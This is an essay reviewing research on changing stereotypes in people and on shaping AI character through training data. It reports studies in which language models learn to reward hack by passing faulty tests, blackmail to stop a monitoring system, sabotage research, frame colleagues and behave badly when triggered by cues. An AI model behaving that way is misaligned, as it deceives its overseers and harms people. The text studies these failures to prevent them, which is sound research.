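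The propositional account has more trouble explaining the Würzburg result. Its defenders can answer the Yale result by saying that supposing something isn't believing it, but the Würzburg students read a long, vivid story, accepted it in their ratings and kept their IAT preference. Richard Petty and others have proposed a compromise in which a rejected idea stays in memory with a tag marking it as false. A person with time to think would find the tag, while a fast test might detect the idea without it. The strict associative account now looks hard to defend, but any replacement has to explain why accepting information sometimes doesn't change people's implicit attitudes.

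### Inoculation prompting

Developers face a related problem when a model learns to reward hack. This can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model that learned to fake test results also starts to cooperate with malicious users or undermine oversight. This probably happens because pretraining text links cheating with bad character, so training a model to cheat makes it more like the characters who cheat.

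In 2025, teams led by Daniel Tan and Nevan Wichers introduced a remedy called inoculation prompting. The developer adds an instruction during training that permits or requests the unwanted behaviour, then removes the instruction afterwards. Monte MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic tried this with reinforcement learning. Their models still learned to reward hack, but the misbehaviour didn't spread.

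A toy calculation shows what the instruction might change. Suppose the odds are 100 to 1 that a model is playing a good character rather than a bad one, and the bad character is ten times as likely to cheat. Each example of cheating multiplies the odds of the bad character by ten, so two examples make the odds even. If the prompt permits cheating, the good character would cheat just as readily, so the examples would not change the odds.

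Training doesn't literally update odds, but the calculation separates two things that documents could change, the starting odds and the link between cheating and bad character. Stories about good AIs might raise the starting odds to 1,000 to 1, but a third example of cheating would then make them even. Documents that broke the link would protect the model no matter how many examples followed.

### Documents in praise of cheating

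Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tried to use documents to break the link. They trained Llama 3.3 70B, a finished assistant, on equal amounts of synthetic documents and ordinary web text. The synthetic documents, about 56,000 in all (200 million tokens), presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find and repair flaws. One is a fictional magazine article from 2035 about how researchers learned to love reward hacking.

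The model seemed to accept the idea. It endorsed reward hacking more than the original Llama did on every test, most of which Jose and Stastny adapted from Slocum and colleagues. It also judged examples of its own cheating more favourably.

Jose and Stastny then used reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with faulty tests, which a model could pass by cheating, for instance by ending the program before the tests ran. The prompt hinted at how to cheat. They measured misalignment as an average of ten scores. Eight came from simulated conversations, one from a scenario in which the model could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system, and one from a scenario in which it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules.

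After learning to cheat, the models that had trained on the documents were more misaligned than those that hadn't. The four runs with documents had misalignment scores between 0.37 and 0.55, while the five runs without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Of the 126 ways to divide nine scores into groups of four and five, only one puts the four highest scores in the group of four (p = 0.008).

Part of the gap existed before the model learned to cheat. The documents alone raised the rate of misbehaviour in the blackmail scenario from about 0 to about 0.9, which adds roughly 0.09 to an average of ten scores. Jose and Stastny aren't sure why the documents had this effect. Leaving that scenario out shows the effect of learning to cheat more clearly.

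| Model | Before reinforcement learning | After learning to cheat | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without documents | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.033 |
| With documents | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.134 |

By this measure, the increase was four times as large in the models trained on the documents. When the document-trained model practised on problems with the loopholes closed, its score rose only to 0.334, so most of the increase came from cheating. Models trained on the documents started cheating sooner, but Jose and Stastny argue that these models did not receive more training in cheating overall, because a model stops learning once it cheats successfully on every attempt.

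Inoculation prompting reduced misalignment in the same setting. Among models without the documents, those that cheated under a prompt permitting it scored about the same as those that never learned to cheat. The method also helped models with the documents, although one of the prompts was unreliable there. It may not work for every model, since Satvik Golechha and others found no benefit in a similar experiment.

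The control experiment suggests that the difficulty was in overriding an existing association. About 19,000 other documents (59 million tokens) described reward-hacking AIs as consequentialists, who judge actions by their outcomes. Llama had no strong prior association between reward hacking and consequentialism, and learning to cheat without these documents did not change how often it gave consequentialist reasons. When it was trained on the documents first, it gave such reasons much more often after learning to cheat. The documents alone did not have this effect, so the later training must have activated the association they had taught.

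Li and colleagues, who developed Model Spec midtraining, had made an even odder link. According to Jose and Stastny, the midtraining documents connected a taste for certain cheeses with pro-American values, and training a model in one then brought out the other. Nothing in ordinary text conflicts with that connection.

Jose and Stastny conclude that documents on this scale can add an association but can't override an existing one of similar depth. They acknowledge that this distinction is a simplification, because their documents also added a new link between reward hacking and helpfulness. The two experiments also differed in other ways, and a change in moral reasoning may be easier to produce than a general absence of misconduct.

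The content of the documents may also have contributed. The imaginary magazine article praises reward hacking, but it also describes hospital managers who manipulated waiting times and teachers who altered pupils' answers. Jose and Stastny suspect that their documents strengthened the link they were meant to break, and passages like these could be why. The article also praises AIs that report the loopholes they find, while the models in training just used them. That mismatch can't be the whole explanation, since the model did approve of its own cheating, but documents about the specific cheats might have worked better.

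The experiment used one model and one set of tasks, and it trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network. A company could also use far more text. Even so, the result is a serious warning about checking such training with belief tests, because a developer who relied on them would have expected the documents to help.

### Statements that lose their "not"

A document that tries to override a bad association usually has to mention it. Mayne and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on ordinary documents have trouble learning that a statement is false, or true only under some condition, and may learn the statement itself instead. They call this negation neglect. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mayne's team found the same difficulty with safety-relevant behaviour.

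The training method makes this plausible. To predict a document in which an AI gives dangerous advice, a model has to raise the probability of every word of that advice. A sentence at the end condemning the advice adds a few more words to predict, but it can't affect how the model predicts the advice itself, because the model predicts each word using only the words before it.

O'Brien and colleagues tried to avoid old associations by adding a new token to the model's vocabulary to name a quarantine mode. The token had no associations to override because the model had never seen it. They midtrained a 120-billion-parameter base model on 300 million tokens of documents in which AIs behave badly in quarantine mode and well outside it. In one document, an AI tells someone with jaw pain and a heavy left arm to rest and take ibuprofen, followed by a note that outside quarantine the AI would have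 urged emergency care.

After general chat training, the team fine-tuned the model on thousands of examples of harmful advice, using a prompt that put it in quarantine mode, then tested it without that prompt. It gave harmful advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model given the same prompts but no such documents. It averaged 17% on six broader tests of misalignment, compared with 41% for the other model. It still picked up harmless habits from the examples, such as answering in German. Inoculation prompting did better on harmful advice and about equally well on the broader tests.

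However, the bad behaviour was not reliably confined to the quarantine mode. Prompts without the new token also brought it back when they used ordinary words with a similar meaning.

| Mode named in the prompt | Harmful advice | Broader misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 17% |
| Quarantine | 51% | 37% |
| Simulation | 43% | 33% |
| Sandbox | 38% | 27% |

Before training on harmful advice, the model almost never misbehaved under any of the four prompts. It had no earlier associations with the new token, but it did have associations with the words the documents used to explain that token.

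More documents did not reliably help. In a separate series of models, harmful advice fell to 26% with 300 million tokens of documents, then rose to 38% with 1.8 billion. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that negation neglect may be the reason, but haven't tested this. Each document both depicts bad behaviour and restricts it to one mode, and with enough repetition the depiction may affect the model more than the restriction does. The method also worked poorly in a smaller model and inconsistently in a larger one. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) describes a variant in which the developer deletes the new token before release so that no user can type it, but related words might still have the same effect.

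In Tice and colleagues' documents, an AI often considers a harmful action before rejecting it, so training on them could in principle lead to negation neglect. But the trained models made far fewer misaligned choices, so they evidently learned that the AI rejects the harmful action. One reason may be that the AI does something else instead, such as accepting a shutdown. A model can learn "the AI accepted the shutdown" without handling any negation, while "the AI did not resist the shutdown" still pairs the AI with resistance. Similarly, one of the two procedures that reversed people's impressions in *The robustness of implicit evaluation updating* combined negation with replacement.

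### The task of positive text about AI

Some positive text about AI clearly adds a new association. The assistant's character is badly underspecified, as nostalgebraist argued, and a base model has read little about an AI that is comfortable with being switched off. Documents about such an AI contradict old stories no more than a biography of an honest banker contradicts films about crooked ones. A model can represent both characters, and the developer only needs to make the new one more likely. The speed of the effect fits this view. In Tice and colleagues' experiments, adding positive documents in a short final stage of training cut misaligned choices to 1%.

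But a model that blackmails someone in most test runs already has some tendency that the new text must overcome. It has still learned from the original stories, and they may affect its behaviour in similar situations. The strongest evidence that positive text leaves old associations in place is that Tice and colleagues' positive documents did not protect against emergent misalignment from harmful advice. In terms of the toy calculation, the documents had improved the starting odds without weakening the link between one kind of bad behaviour and the rest.

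Both descriptions are probably right about different parts of the model's behaviour. Training on positive text can add a good character and make it the default, which may be enough for an assistant that nobody trains further. No one has yet shown that it changes what a model learns about its own character when later training rewards cheating. Inoculation prompting has the best evidence for changing that, but it requires the developer to control the later training.

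Tice and colleagues could train their filtered model, which had text about AI removed from its pretraining data, on the same good documents and see whether the effects last longer when there is less to override. But this would not settle whether the documents add a new association or override an old one, because the link between cheating and bad character comes from stories about people as well as machines, and the filtered model would have learned it too.

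Most positive text about AI describes admirable AIs, which adds new examples, as the subway rescue did. A developer could instead write documents explaining why the old stories portray AI as they do. Novelists made their computers murderous because a plot needs a villain, and most of them were writing before anyone had built a language model. Explaining this would change what the stories are evidence of, as the fire changed the burglary. The idea could fail in the same way as Jose and Stastny's documents, which also tried to reinterpret something bad and made matters worse. But the explanation is true, so a model would have less reason to doubt it.

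## When good examples are treated as exceptions

Someone who believes lawyers are outgoing and then meets a shy one may believe it less strongly. Or they may decide that this lawyer is a special case, perhaps a tax specialist who rarely sees clients, and go on believing that other lawyers are outgoing. Psychologists call the second response subtyping. A model that reads about an admirable AI could similarly learn that this AI is good and still expect other AIs to behave as they do in films.

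### Concentrated and scattered evidence

Weber and Crocker (1983) tested three accounts of how stereotypes change. In the bookkeeping account, people adjust a stereotype slightly with each group member they meet. In the conversion account, a few striking exceptions can overturn it. In the subtyping account, people set striking exceptions aside, so the stereotype survives.

Participants read descriptions of members of a group, such as lawyers. Everyone saw the same amount of evidence against the stereotype, but some saw it concentrated in a few people who contradicted the stereotype in every way, and others saw it spread across many people who each contradicted it a little. The stereotype stayed stronger after concentrated evidence, as subtyping predicts. Conversion predicts the opposite, and bookkeeping predicts no difference. A further experiment suggested that this was because participants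 thought the dramatic exceptions were unrepresentative of the group.

Johnston and Hewstone (1992), in *Cognitive models of stereotype change*, also found that stereotypes changed most when the contradicting evidence was scattered across several group members. How typical of the group those members seemed was the only explanation they tested that accounted for the change.

Spicer and Sanborn (2017), in *A Rational Approach to Stereotype Change*, showed 116 students descriptions of 90 lawyers, each with three traits. Two-thirds of the traits, such as "lazy", "messy" and "shy", contradicted the stereotype of lawyers. Half the students saw these traits concentrated in 60 lawyers who had no other traits, and the other half saw them spread as evenly as possible. Both groups came to expect more lawyers to be lazy or messy, but the first group expected fewer than the second, even though the "exceptions"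 were two-thirds of the lawyers they had read about.

Spicer and Sanborn wanted to know whether subtyping is irrational. In their model, a person sorts group members into clusters and makes a separate estimate for each. With a mild prior expectation, the chance that the next member of a cluster fits the stereotype is

(members who fit + 1) / (all members + 2)

Suppose 20 lawyers fit the stereotype and 10 don't. If a person groups them all in one cluster, the estimated chance that the next lawyer fits the stereotype is 21/32, or 65.6%. If the exceptions have their own cluster, the chances are 21/22 in the larger cluster and 1/12 in the smaller one, and the average weighted by cluster size is 66.4%. So putting exceptions in a separate category makes almost no difference in this example, as long as the person still counts them. Someone who thought only of the larger cluster would estimate 21/22,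 or 95%.

The students probably did not disregard the exceptions altogether, because the version of the model that leaves out the smaller cluster fitted their answers worst. But the version that fitted best put each lawyer in a separate cluster and so predicted no difference between the two groups of students, which leaves the effect of concentration largely unexplained.

Striking exceptions sometimes change a stereotype. Hewstone, Johnston and Aird (1992) either concentrated the evidence against a stereotype in two extreme group members or spread it across six milder ones. They found some support for conversion when participants thought of the group as uniform, perhaps because an exception stands out more in such a group.

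### Grounds for an exception

People can subtype someone, or treat him as an exception to a stereotype, because of a seemingly irrelevant detail. Kunda and Oleson (1995), in *Maintaining Stereotypes in the Face of Disconfirmation*, had participants read about an introverted lawyer. Those who learned nothing else about him came to see lawyers in general as less outgoing. Those who also learned the size of his firm, which has no obvious connection with introversion, kept their stereotype whether the firm was large or small. Apparently either detail let them think of him as a special kind of lawyer.

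A study guide from the textbook publisher Zanichelli (2016) gives the usual advice. People should see evidence against a stereotype repeatedly, so that they can't explain it away, and from many members of the group, so that they can't treat those members as a separate subtype. Research on typicality adds that these members should be ordinary in other respects and contradict the stereotype only moderately.

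The quiz about famous people did almost the opposite. Martin Luther King and Michael Jordan are extreme examples, and people can admire both without thinking differently about a Black neighbour. Subtyping may help explain why the quiz had so little effect in large replications. It doesn't explain why the effects of the more successful interventions in Lai and colleagues' contest faded, since people who dismissed the examples as exceptions should have shown little initial change.

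Anthropic's stories about a superintelligence that follows its constitution perfectly also describe an extreme case, yet they reduced misbehaviour. The psychologists' advice may not apply directly to language models, because Kunda and Oleson think people look for excuses to keep their stereotypes, and there is no obvious reason a language model would do the same.

But a model can learn an exception without any such motive, because training rewards it for using any detail that helps predict the next word. If all the kind AIs in its training text are called Claude and all the treacherous ones have other names, the model can use the name to predict all the stories well without changing what it expects of an AI called something else. Berglund's experiment with Pangolin, the assistant that responds in German, shows that a model can attach a habit to a single name.

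### "Claude" and "you"

Kutasov and colleagues tested how much an AI's name affects its behavior, using a scenario in which the AI could sabotage cancer research. They ran the scenario on Claude Sonnet 4 several times, replacing the AI's name with randomly chosen ones. The model misbehaved much less when the AI was called Claude, but it still did so quite often.

They think the model partly stopped acting as its safety-trained character when the scenario gave it another name. An unfamiliar name might also have made the scenario look more like fiction, in which case the model may have been writing a villain rather than deciding what to do itself. Giving the model other names in routine office work, with no dramatic plot, would help distinguish these explanations.

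Telling a model its name does not always make it safer. The student project *Alignment fine tuning induces conditional misalignment* trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 10,000 conversations meant to be helpful and harmless. A default setting added a sentence to the start of every conversation saying that the model was Qwen, made by Alibaba Cloud. After training, the model gave misaligned answers 5.0% of the time when the prompt included that sentence and 2.1% of the time when it did not. The original model gave none in either case.

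Some of the conversations may have contained bad advice, and the model seems to have linked whatever it learned from them to the sentence that always came first. The effect appeared with all three random seeds, but it was small and came almost entirely from questions the student had written. The sentence also made the model less coherent. Still, the project suggests that a name triggers whatever training has linked to it, good or bad.

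Kutasov and colleagues used stories to try to improve what the model expects of AIs in general, beyond the Claude character. The overall fall in misbehaviour doesn't show whether they succeeded, because it could have come mainly from scenarios in which the model was already in the Claude character.

A version of Weber and Crocker's experiment could test whether spreading good behaviour across many AIs prevents a model from treating Claude as an exception. Researchers would train one copy of a model on stories in which every good AI is called Claude, and another on the same stories with the good AIs given thousands of different names. They would then test both copies as Claude and under names that appear in neither set. If the second copy behaved better under the unfamiliar names, that would indicate that spreading the good behaviour had worked.

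A model may learn that Claude is good without fully treating itself as Claude. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution, then asked them open-ended questions in two forms, "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". The answers to the two forms differed in how well they matched the constitution. The gap remained when later chat training included good answers about values, and it appeared even in Claude Opus 4.5, a finished commercial model.

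Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is not fully attached to the Claude character. The wording may also matter for a simpler reason, which is that a model asked about Claude can answer with facts from the documents, much as an employee can recite the company's values. The clerks in Baines and colleagues' study could still endorse the charter after they had stopped following it.

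The same missing connection might explain why OpenAI found no consistent benefit in its more realistic tests from documents about fictional AIs. A model could learn how the AIs in those documents behave without taking them as a guide to its own behaviour. OpenAI did not test this explanation.

### Making the exception on purpose

If a model can learn that one character is an exception, a developer could try to create one deliberately. The Hyperstition project, which generates fiction for training AI, tried this with an invented kind of being, working with Geodesic, the research group behind Tice and colleagues' experiments. The project's report, *Special Persona Training*, describes 40,000 stories of about 10,000 words each, in which angelic creatures are unfailingly helpful to humanity. They are advisers, village elders and members of ordinary households, in settings from ancient Egypt to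 the Great Depression. Each story illustrates three principles from Anthropic's constitution.

Geodesic trained models on the stories about the creatures, then used a system prompt to tell the models, in effect, that they were those creatures. The creatures needed a name with no existing associations. A reader commenting on *Silicon Morality Plays*, an earlier progress report, pointed out that the symbol first proposed was popular with an online subculture. Geodesic replied that it would use a new token instead.

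*Special Persona Training* describes the results as "mildly positive" and gives no figures. The stories seemed to work less well than dense, repetitive text stating that the beings are always good and that the model is one of them. The stories read more like novels than articles, and Geodesic's researchers suspect they contained perhaps a twentieth as much direct description of how the beings behave as the group's usual synthetic documents. In Kurdi and colleagues' experiments, telling people about a pattern had also worked better than showing it to them.

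Without figures, it is hard to say whether the effect was larger than chance would produce. The stories' contribution is also unclear, because telling a model that it is a benevolent being might improve its behaviour without any special training. A control model could receive the same prompt with "angel" in place of the new token.

The report compares the problem to racism. It warns that a model trained on many stories of AIs going mad or betraying humanity may absorb "silicon racism". The project's earlier stories were meant to outweigh this with good AIs, while the angel stories were meant to bypass it.

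The comparison with prejudice fits the problem better than it fits the solution. The old stories do spread a crude generalisation about AIs, and the model is an AI. But telling the model it is an angel doesn't change that generalisation, much as telling someone from a despised group that they aren't like the others doesn't change the prejudice.

The author has doubts too, and suspects that misleading a deployed model about whether it is an angel would cause a lot of confusion. One suggestion in the discussion was to make the claim metaphorically true by describing the model as a good spirit that humanity summoned with a great circle of silicon (a server farm). The author also became more pessimistic that fiction could teach character efficiently, and jokingly proposed trying the AI equivalent of *CocoMelon*, a very repetitive cartoon for toddlers.

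### Good behaviour under some conditions

A deliberate exception is safe only if the model stays on the right side of the boundary. Experiments on conditional misalignment, which is misbehaviour that appears only when something in the prompt triggers it, suggest that this is difficult. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, which made it misbehave more broadly, and then trained it on helpful and harmless conversations. Adding more of these conversations reduced misbehaviour in standard tests, but when the system prompt mentioned coding, misbehaviour persisted even after the largest amount of good training. A second set of harmless conversations produced the same pattern.

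The model had apparently learned to behave well in ordinary conversation, but it did not behave well when coding. This resembles renewal, in which an extinguished fear returns outside the setting where it was extinguished.

A cue can trigger the behavior without exactly matching the one used in training. Dubiński and colleagues also trained models to answer as Hitler, using an inoculation prompt to keep the effect from spreading. According to the Qwen project's summary, these models gave misaligned answers 6% of the time without a system prompt and 13% with the inoculation prompt. Prompts that shared only a few words with it, or that gave the opposite instruction, also produced misaligned answers. The behavior that O'Brien and colleagues tried to confine to a quarantine mode appeared outside it in much the same way.

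Training on documents may not solve this problem. Jose and Stastny report that Khursheed, Sosis and Roger (2026) found no improvement in alignment, and more conditional misalignment, when they added synthetic documents to chat training based on a constitution.

### Staying in character

A developer could try to give a model one very good character and make sure it always plays that character, or try to improve what the model expects of any AI it might play.

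The case for relying on one character is strongest if that character controls everything the model does. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic favour a view like this, but they leave open how complete it is and whether a model could have goals that don't belong to the assistant character. A single character is also easier to train. Gregg and colleagues' experiments, like Jose and Stastny's, suggest that adding a new association is easier than overriding an old one. And some AIs deceive people, so a model that expected every AI to be honest would be a poor choice for monitoring other AIs.

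The reason to change the general expectation about AI is that models slip out of character. Companies that build products on a commercial model often give it a new name. Users write jailbreaks to draw out a different character, and Anthropic's blackmail tests suggest that an unfamiliar situation can have a similar effect without anyone intending it.

Even rare slips out of good character can cause most of a model's misbehaviour. Suppose a model slips in 1 of every 100 conversations, and misbehaves in 1 in 1,000 conversations when in character and 4 in 10 when out of it. In 100,000 conversations, it will misbehave about 99 times in character and 400 times out of it. Perfecting the good character would prevent at most 99 of these cases, while reducing the rate of misbehaviour outside it to 1 in 10 would prevent 300.

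One participant in a discussion of an early version of Tice and colleagues' paper argued that good text in pretraining could also improve the characters a developer doesn't want, as well as the building blocks from which a model makes any character. The paper gives some support to the idea that documents can improve more than one named character. In the main tests, Tice and colleagues told their models only that they were AI assistants, with no name, and the good documents still greatly reduced misaligned choices.

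On present evidence, relying on one good character is riskier than changing what a model expects of AIs in general, because behaviours have spread beyond the limits researchers tried to set for them. Changing the general expectation does not require a model to believe that all AIs are good. It can know that HAL 9000 murders the crew, and write a convincing sequel on request, while still expecting an assistant to be honest whatever name a company gives it.

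## Interventions whose effects lasted, and their counterparts in training

The five-minute exercises that Lai and colleagues tested lost most of their effect within about a day. A few other interventions, including a ten-minute doorstep conversation, a course on breaking bad habits and a football league, changed what people said or did months later, and in one case perhaps two years later. Most of them changed something narrower than prejudice in general.

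### Conversations on the doorstep

*Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) reports three experiments with political canvassers, which built on one the pair had published in 2016. In the earlier experiment, 56 canvassers went door to door in Miami to talk about transgender people. The county had recently passed a law protecting them from discrimination, and campaigners feared a backlash. The canvasser asked for the voter's opinion, showed a video with arguments on both sides, and asked about a time when other people had judged the voter for being different. The canvasser then encouraged the voter to see a parallel with transgender people's lives. The conversation took about ten minutes.

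The design made it hard for voters to guess what the researchers wanted to hear. The researchers recruited them by post for an online opinion survey that seemed unrelated to canvassing. They then randomly chose which households would hear about transgender people and which about recycling, and compared the 501 people who came to the door. The follow-up surveys hid a few relevant questions among dozens of others.

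Voters who had discussed transgender people felt about 10 points warmer towards them, on a 100-point scale, than voters who had discussed recycling. By comparison, Americans' average rating of gay men and lesbians rose by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. The difference between the two groups of voters was significant in every survey, the last of them three months after the conversation. When the researchers showed both groups an advertisement attacking the law, support for it fell in both, but the gap between them remained.

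The three later experiments reached 6,869 voters in seven places. The table gives the average effect across all follow-up surveys. This average includes everyone who came to the door, even people who ended the conversation at once, so the effect on those who stayed to talk was somewhat larger.

| Subject | Content of the conversation | Effect (d) | Last survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transgender people, Miami | Personal stories, video and arguments | 0.16 | 3 months |
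| Unauthorised immigrants | Personal stories and arguments | 0.08 | 3 to 6 months |
| Unauthorised immigrants | Arguments only | 0.02 | 3 to 6 months |
| Transgender people, four cities | Personal stories, a story on video and arguments | 0.08 | 1 month |
| Transgender people, four cities | A story on video and arguments | 0.08 | 1 month |
| Transgender people, by phone | Personal stories and arguments | 0.04 | 1 month |

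The immigration experiment gives the clearest evidence that exchanging personal stories mattered. In the full version, canvassers asked voters about a time someone had shown them compassion, talked about an immigrant they themselves knew, and listened without criticising. They also corrected common misconceptions and argued for more generous policies. The short version kept the corrections and arguments but dropped the stories, and its effect was indistinguishable from zero.

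The full conversations were also longer, averaging 11 minutes compared with 5. Kalla and Broockman reply that in the four-city experiment, the shorter version with only a video story worked as well as the full one. This is weak evidence about length, because the two versions differed by less than three minutes and the estimate of the difference between their effects was imprecise.

All these effects are small. The conversations about immigration had an effect on support for immigrants' rights of 0.11 after a week and 0.08 after three to six months. Lai and colleagues' eight interventions still had an average effect of 0.06 after a few days, which is not much less than 0.08. The comparison is loose, since Lai and colleagues used the IAT and the conversation study used questionnaires, but it suggests that the conversations are unusual mainly because their effects faded so little. Researchers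 could detect such small effects of the conversations partly because they had surveyed each voter's views beforehand.

The original explanation for the lasting effect was that people keep an attitude longer if they worked it out for themselves. Kalla and Broockman (2023), in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, later tested the parts of the conversation separately. Leaving out the prompts to reason from one's own experience did not weaken the effect, and hearing about the experiences of people in the other group was enough to produce it. This counts against the original explanation, although people who discuss a story with a stranger at the door are doing more than listening.

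The four canvassing experiments measured outcomes only with survey questions. Voters' stated views changed for months, but the experiments did not measure whether voters treated immigrants or transgender people any differently.

### Prejudice as a habit

Devine, Forscher and colleagues (2012), in *Long-term reduction in implicit race bias*, compared implicit bias to a bad habit, which people can break if they notice it, care about it and practise doing something else. They tested a programme based on this idea with 91 students. Everyone took a race IAT and learned their score. A randomly chosen 53 then watched a 45-minute slideshow about the harm that bias does and learned five strategies:

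- replacing a stereotyped response with an unbiased one
- imagining people who contradict the stereotype
- finding out about the individual
- taking the other person's point of view
- looking for chances to meet people from the other group

The students thought of situations where they could use each strategy, and over the following weeks they reported how using the strategies had gone. They took the IAT again four and eight weeks after the slideshow.

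| Average IAT score | Before | After 4 weeks | After 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the programme | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Without the programme | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.47 |

This effect on the IAT lasted far longer than any Lai and colleagues found for their exercises. However, nearly half of the difference at four weeks came from an unexplained rise in the control group, which may well be due to chance in a group of 38. The programme also made students more concerned about discrimination and readier to admit that they might act with bias themselves, but it did not change what they said about Black people.

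A larger study did not reproduce the effect on the IAT. In *Breaking the prejudice habit* (2017), Forscher, Mitamura and colleagues gave the programme to 136 students, compared them with 156 others, and tested everyone every two days for two weeks. Scores fell by about 0.15 in both groups. Practice with the test could have produced the whole decline, and it could also have hidden a real effect of the programme. Forscher and colleagues think that if their test was fair, the 2012 result is more likely to be a false positive than their own result is to be a false negative.

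The effect on concern about discrimination did replicate. Students in the programme were also more likely to mention other people's bias when they described their thoughts and conversations, and to call it wrong. There was little sign that practising the strategies mattered. Students reported using them an average of about nine times in two weeks, and less often as the days went by. Those who used them more did not have lower IAT scores.

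Two years later, the researchers invited the same students to what looked like an unrelated study for the campus newspaper. The students read an essay arguing that racial stereotypes are useful and harmless, and wrote a comment for publication. In these comments, 79% of the students who had been through the programme objected to the essay, compared with 48% of the others. In private ratings, both groups disagreed with the essay to a similar extent, and they gave similar amounts to a charity that fights discrimination.

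If the difference is real, the programme made students more willing to speak up without changing what they thought of the essay. But only 77 of the original 292 students completed this part, and the groups differed on only one of three outcomes. The confidence interval for the odds of objecting runs from 1.5 to nearly 13 times the control group's odds.

### Contact and its limits

In 1954 Gordon Allport proposed that contact between groups reduces prejudice when the groups have equal status and a common goal, they need to cooperate, and the authorities support the contact. According to the notes to a podcast episode, *Can contact between groups reduce prejudice?*, a 2006 meta-analysis of 515 studies of contact between groups set the field's benchmark, an effect of 0.4 standard deviations.

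Much of the evidence on contact between groups comes from observing who already mixes with whom. Scacco and Warren (2018), in *Can Social Contact Reduce Prejudice and Discrimination?*, point out that prejudiced people may avoid contact, which would make it look more effective than it is. They therefore randomly assigned 849 young Christian and Muslim men in Kaduna, a Nigerian city with a history of religious riots, to vocational classes with members of both religions, classes with only their own, or no class.

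After sixteen weeks, prejudice had not changed, but men from mixed classes discriminated less against the other religion than men from single-religion classes. Scacco and Warren traced this difference to the single-religion classes, whose members discriminated more than men who had taken no class at all. Mixing seems to have prevented the increase in discrimination that came from spending four months only with one's own group. Without the comparison to men who took no class, contact would have appeared to reduce discrimination.

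*Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq* (Mousa, 2020) followed people for longer. Mousa randomly assigned Christians displaced by Islamic State to football teams that were either all Christian or mixed with Muslims. She recruited 42 Christian teams for a two-month league, according to J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials of social programmes.

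*Building Tolerance*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that Christians with Muslim teammates were 16 percentage points more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team to receive a sportsmanship award. Six months after the league ended, they were 34 points more likely to train with Muslims. They were also 12 points more likely to sign up for a mixed team, though chance could explain that difference.

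The change lasted, but it was largely confined to football. Players from mixed teams were not substantially more likely to visit a restaurant in Mosul, a mostly Muslim city, or to attend a mixed social event, and their attitudes to Muslims did not change consistently.

The players may have learned to get on with Muslims only on a football pitch, much as Bouton's rats learned that a tone was safe only in one chamber. Alternatively, their attitudes may have improved in general, but not enough for them to make a trip to Mosul, which took time and perhaps felt dangerous. Offering them an activity with unfamiliar Muslims that was unrelated to sport, but as safe and convenient as football, would help distinguish these explanations.

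### Norms and the wider society

Behaviour can also change while private beliefs stay much the same. In a year-long experiment in Rwanda, published in 2009, Elizabeth Levy Paluck had some communities listen to a radio soap opera about two villages in conflict, with messages about prejudice and violence, while others listened to one about health. The drama about conflict did little to change listeners' personal beliefs, but it changed what they thought other people considered normal, on matters such as marriage between groups and open disagreement, and it changed some of their behaviour. Because the broadcasts continued throughout the experiment, it doesn't show whether these effects last after exposure stops.

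The largest lasting changes on record did not come from any single intervention. In 2019 Tessa Charlesworth and Mahzarin Banaji analysed 4.4 million online tests taken by Americans. Over about a decade, the average implicit preference for straight people over gay people fell by roughly a third, and that for white people over Black people by roughly a sixth. Preferences about age and disability hardly changed, and the preference for thin people over fat people grew stronger. People chose to take the tests, so part of the change could reflect a change in who took them. But that would not easily explain why some preferences fell while others held steady or rose.

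### What the lasting interventions share

There is only weak evidence that active reasoning made the effects last, although both interventions involved it: the voters talked through their views, and the students in Devine's study made plans. Canvassing worked even when voters did not reason from their own experience, and students who used their strategies more often showed no measurable benefit on the IAT from doing so. Repetition is not essential either, since one conversation was enough in the canvassing experiments.

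Norms could explain several of the other results. *Building Tolerance* attributes the football league's effects to changed norms about mixing, and the Wisconsin students differed in what they would say in public but not in what they thought. A norm can outlast an intervention because other people keep enforcing it. It may also have no effect outside the group that holds it, just as the change in the football players' behaviour did not extend beyond their group. But norms can't explain the canvassing results, because the canvassers spoke to one household at a time and did not speak to its neighbours.

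Nearly all of the lasting effects were on answers and actions that people had time to think about. Only the 2012 habit-breaking study found a lasting effect on an implicit measure, and the larger replication did not reproduce it. Considered views may be easier to change permanently, or the IAT may just be too noisy to detect small lasting effects.

Beyond that, the evidence is too thin to say which ingredients matter. Most of these studies compared a whole package with no intervention or with an unrelated activity. They also differ in their subjects, measures and delays, so comparing them can't isolate a cause.

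### Teaching a model why

A developer can separate the ingredients more easily by training copies of one model on examples that differ in only one way. Kutasov and colleagues did this to separate the effect of good actions from the effect of the reasons for them. They had Claude generate scenarios much like their blackmail and sabotage tests, in which an AI has a goal and an unethical way of achieving it. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the AI did not take the unethical option.

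This helped surprisingly little, reducing the rate of misbehaviour in the tests from 22% to 15%. In many of the training responses, the AI had ignored the unethical option and continued its work.

To get better examples, the researchers instructed the model, while it was writing its responses, to think carefully about its role, be open and honest, and leave final decisions to people. They deleted this instruction before training, so the model was trained only on the responses. In one response, an AI could falsify its performance figures to win an unfair comparison with another system. It explains why that would be wrong, and decides to finish its assigned work and object openly to how the comparison was set up.

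Training on responses like these reduced misbehaviour to about 3%, although the AI behaved well in both sets. The researchers then tried a set of chats in which the AI faces no temptation. In these chats, a user describes an ethical dilemma, such as a chance to reach a reasonable goal by evading oversight, and the AI gives thoughtful advice.

| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in tests |
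|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, good actions | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Scenarios like the tests, good actions and ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

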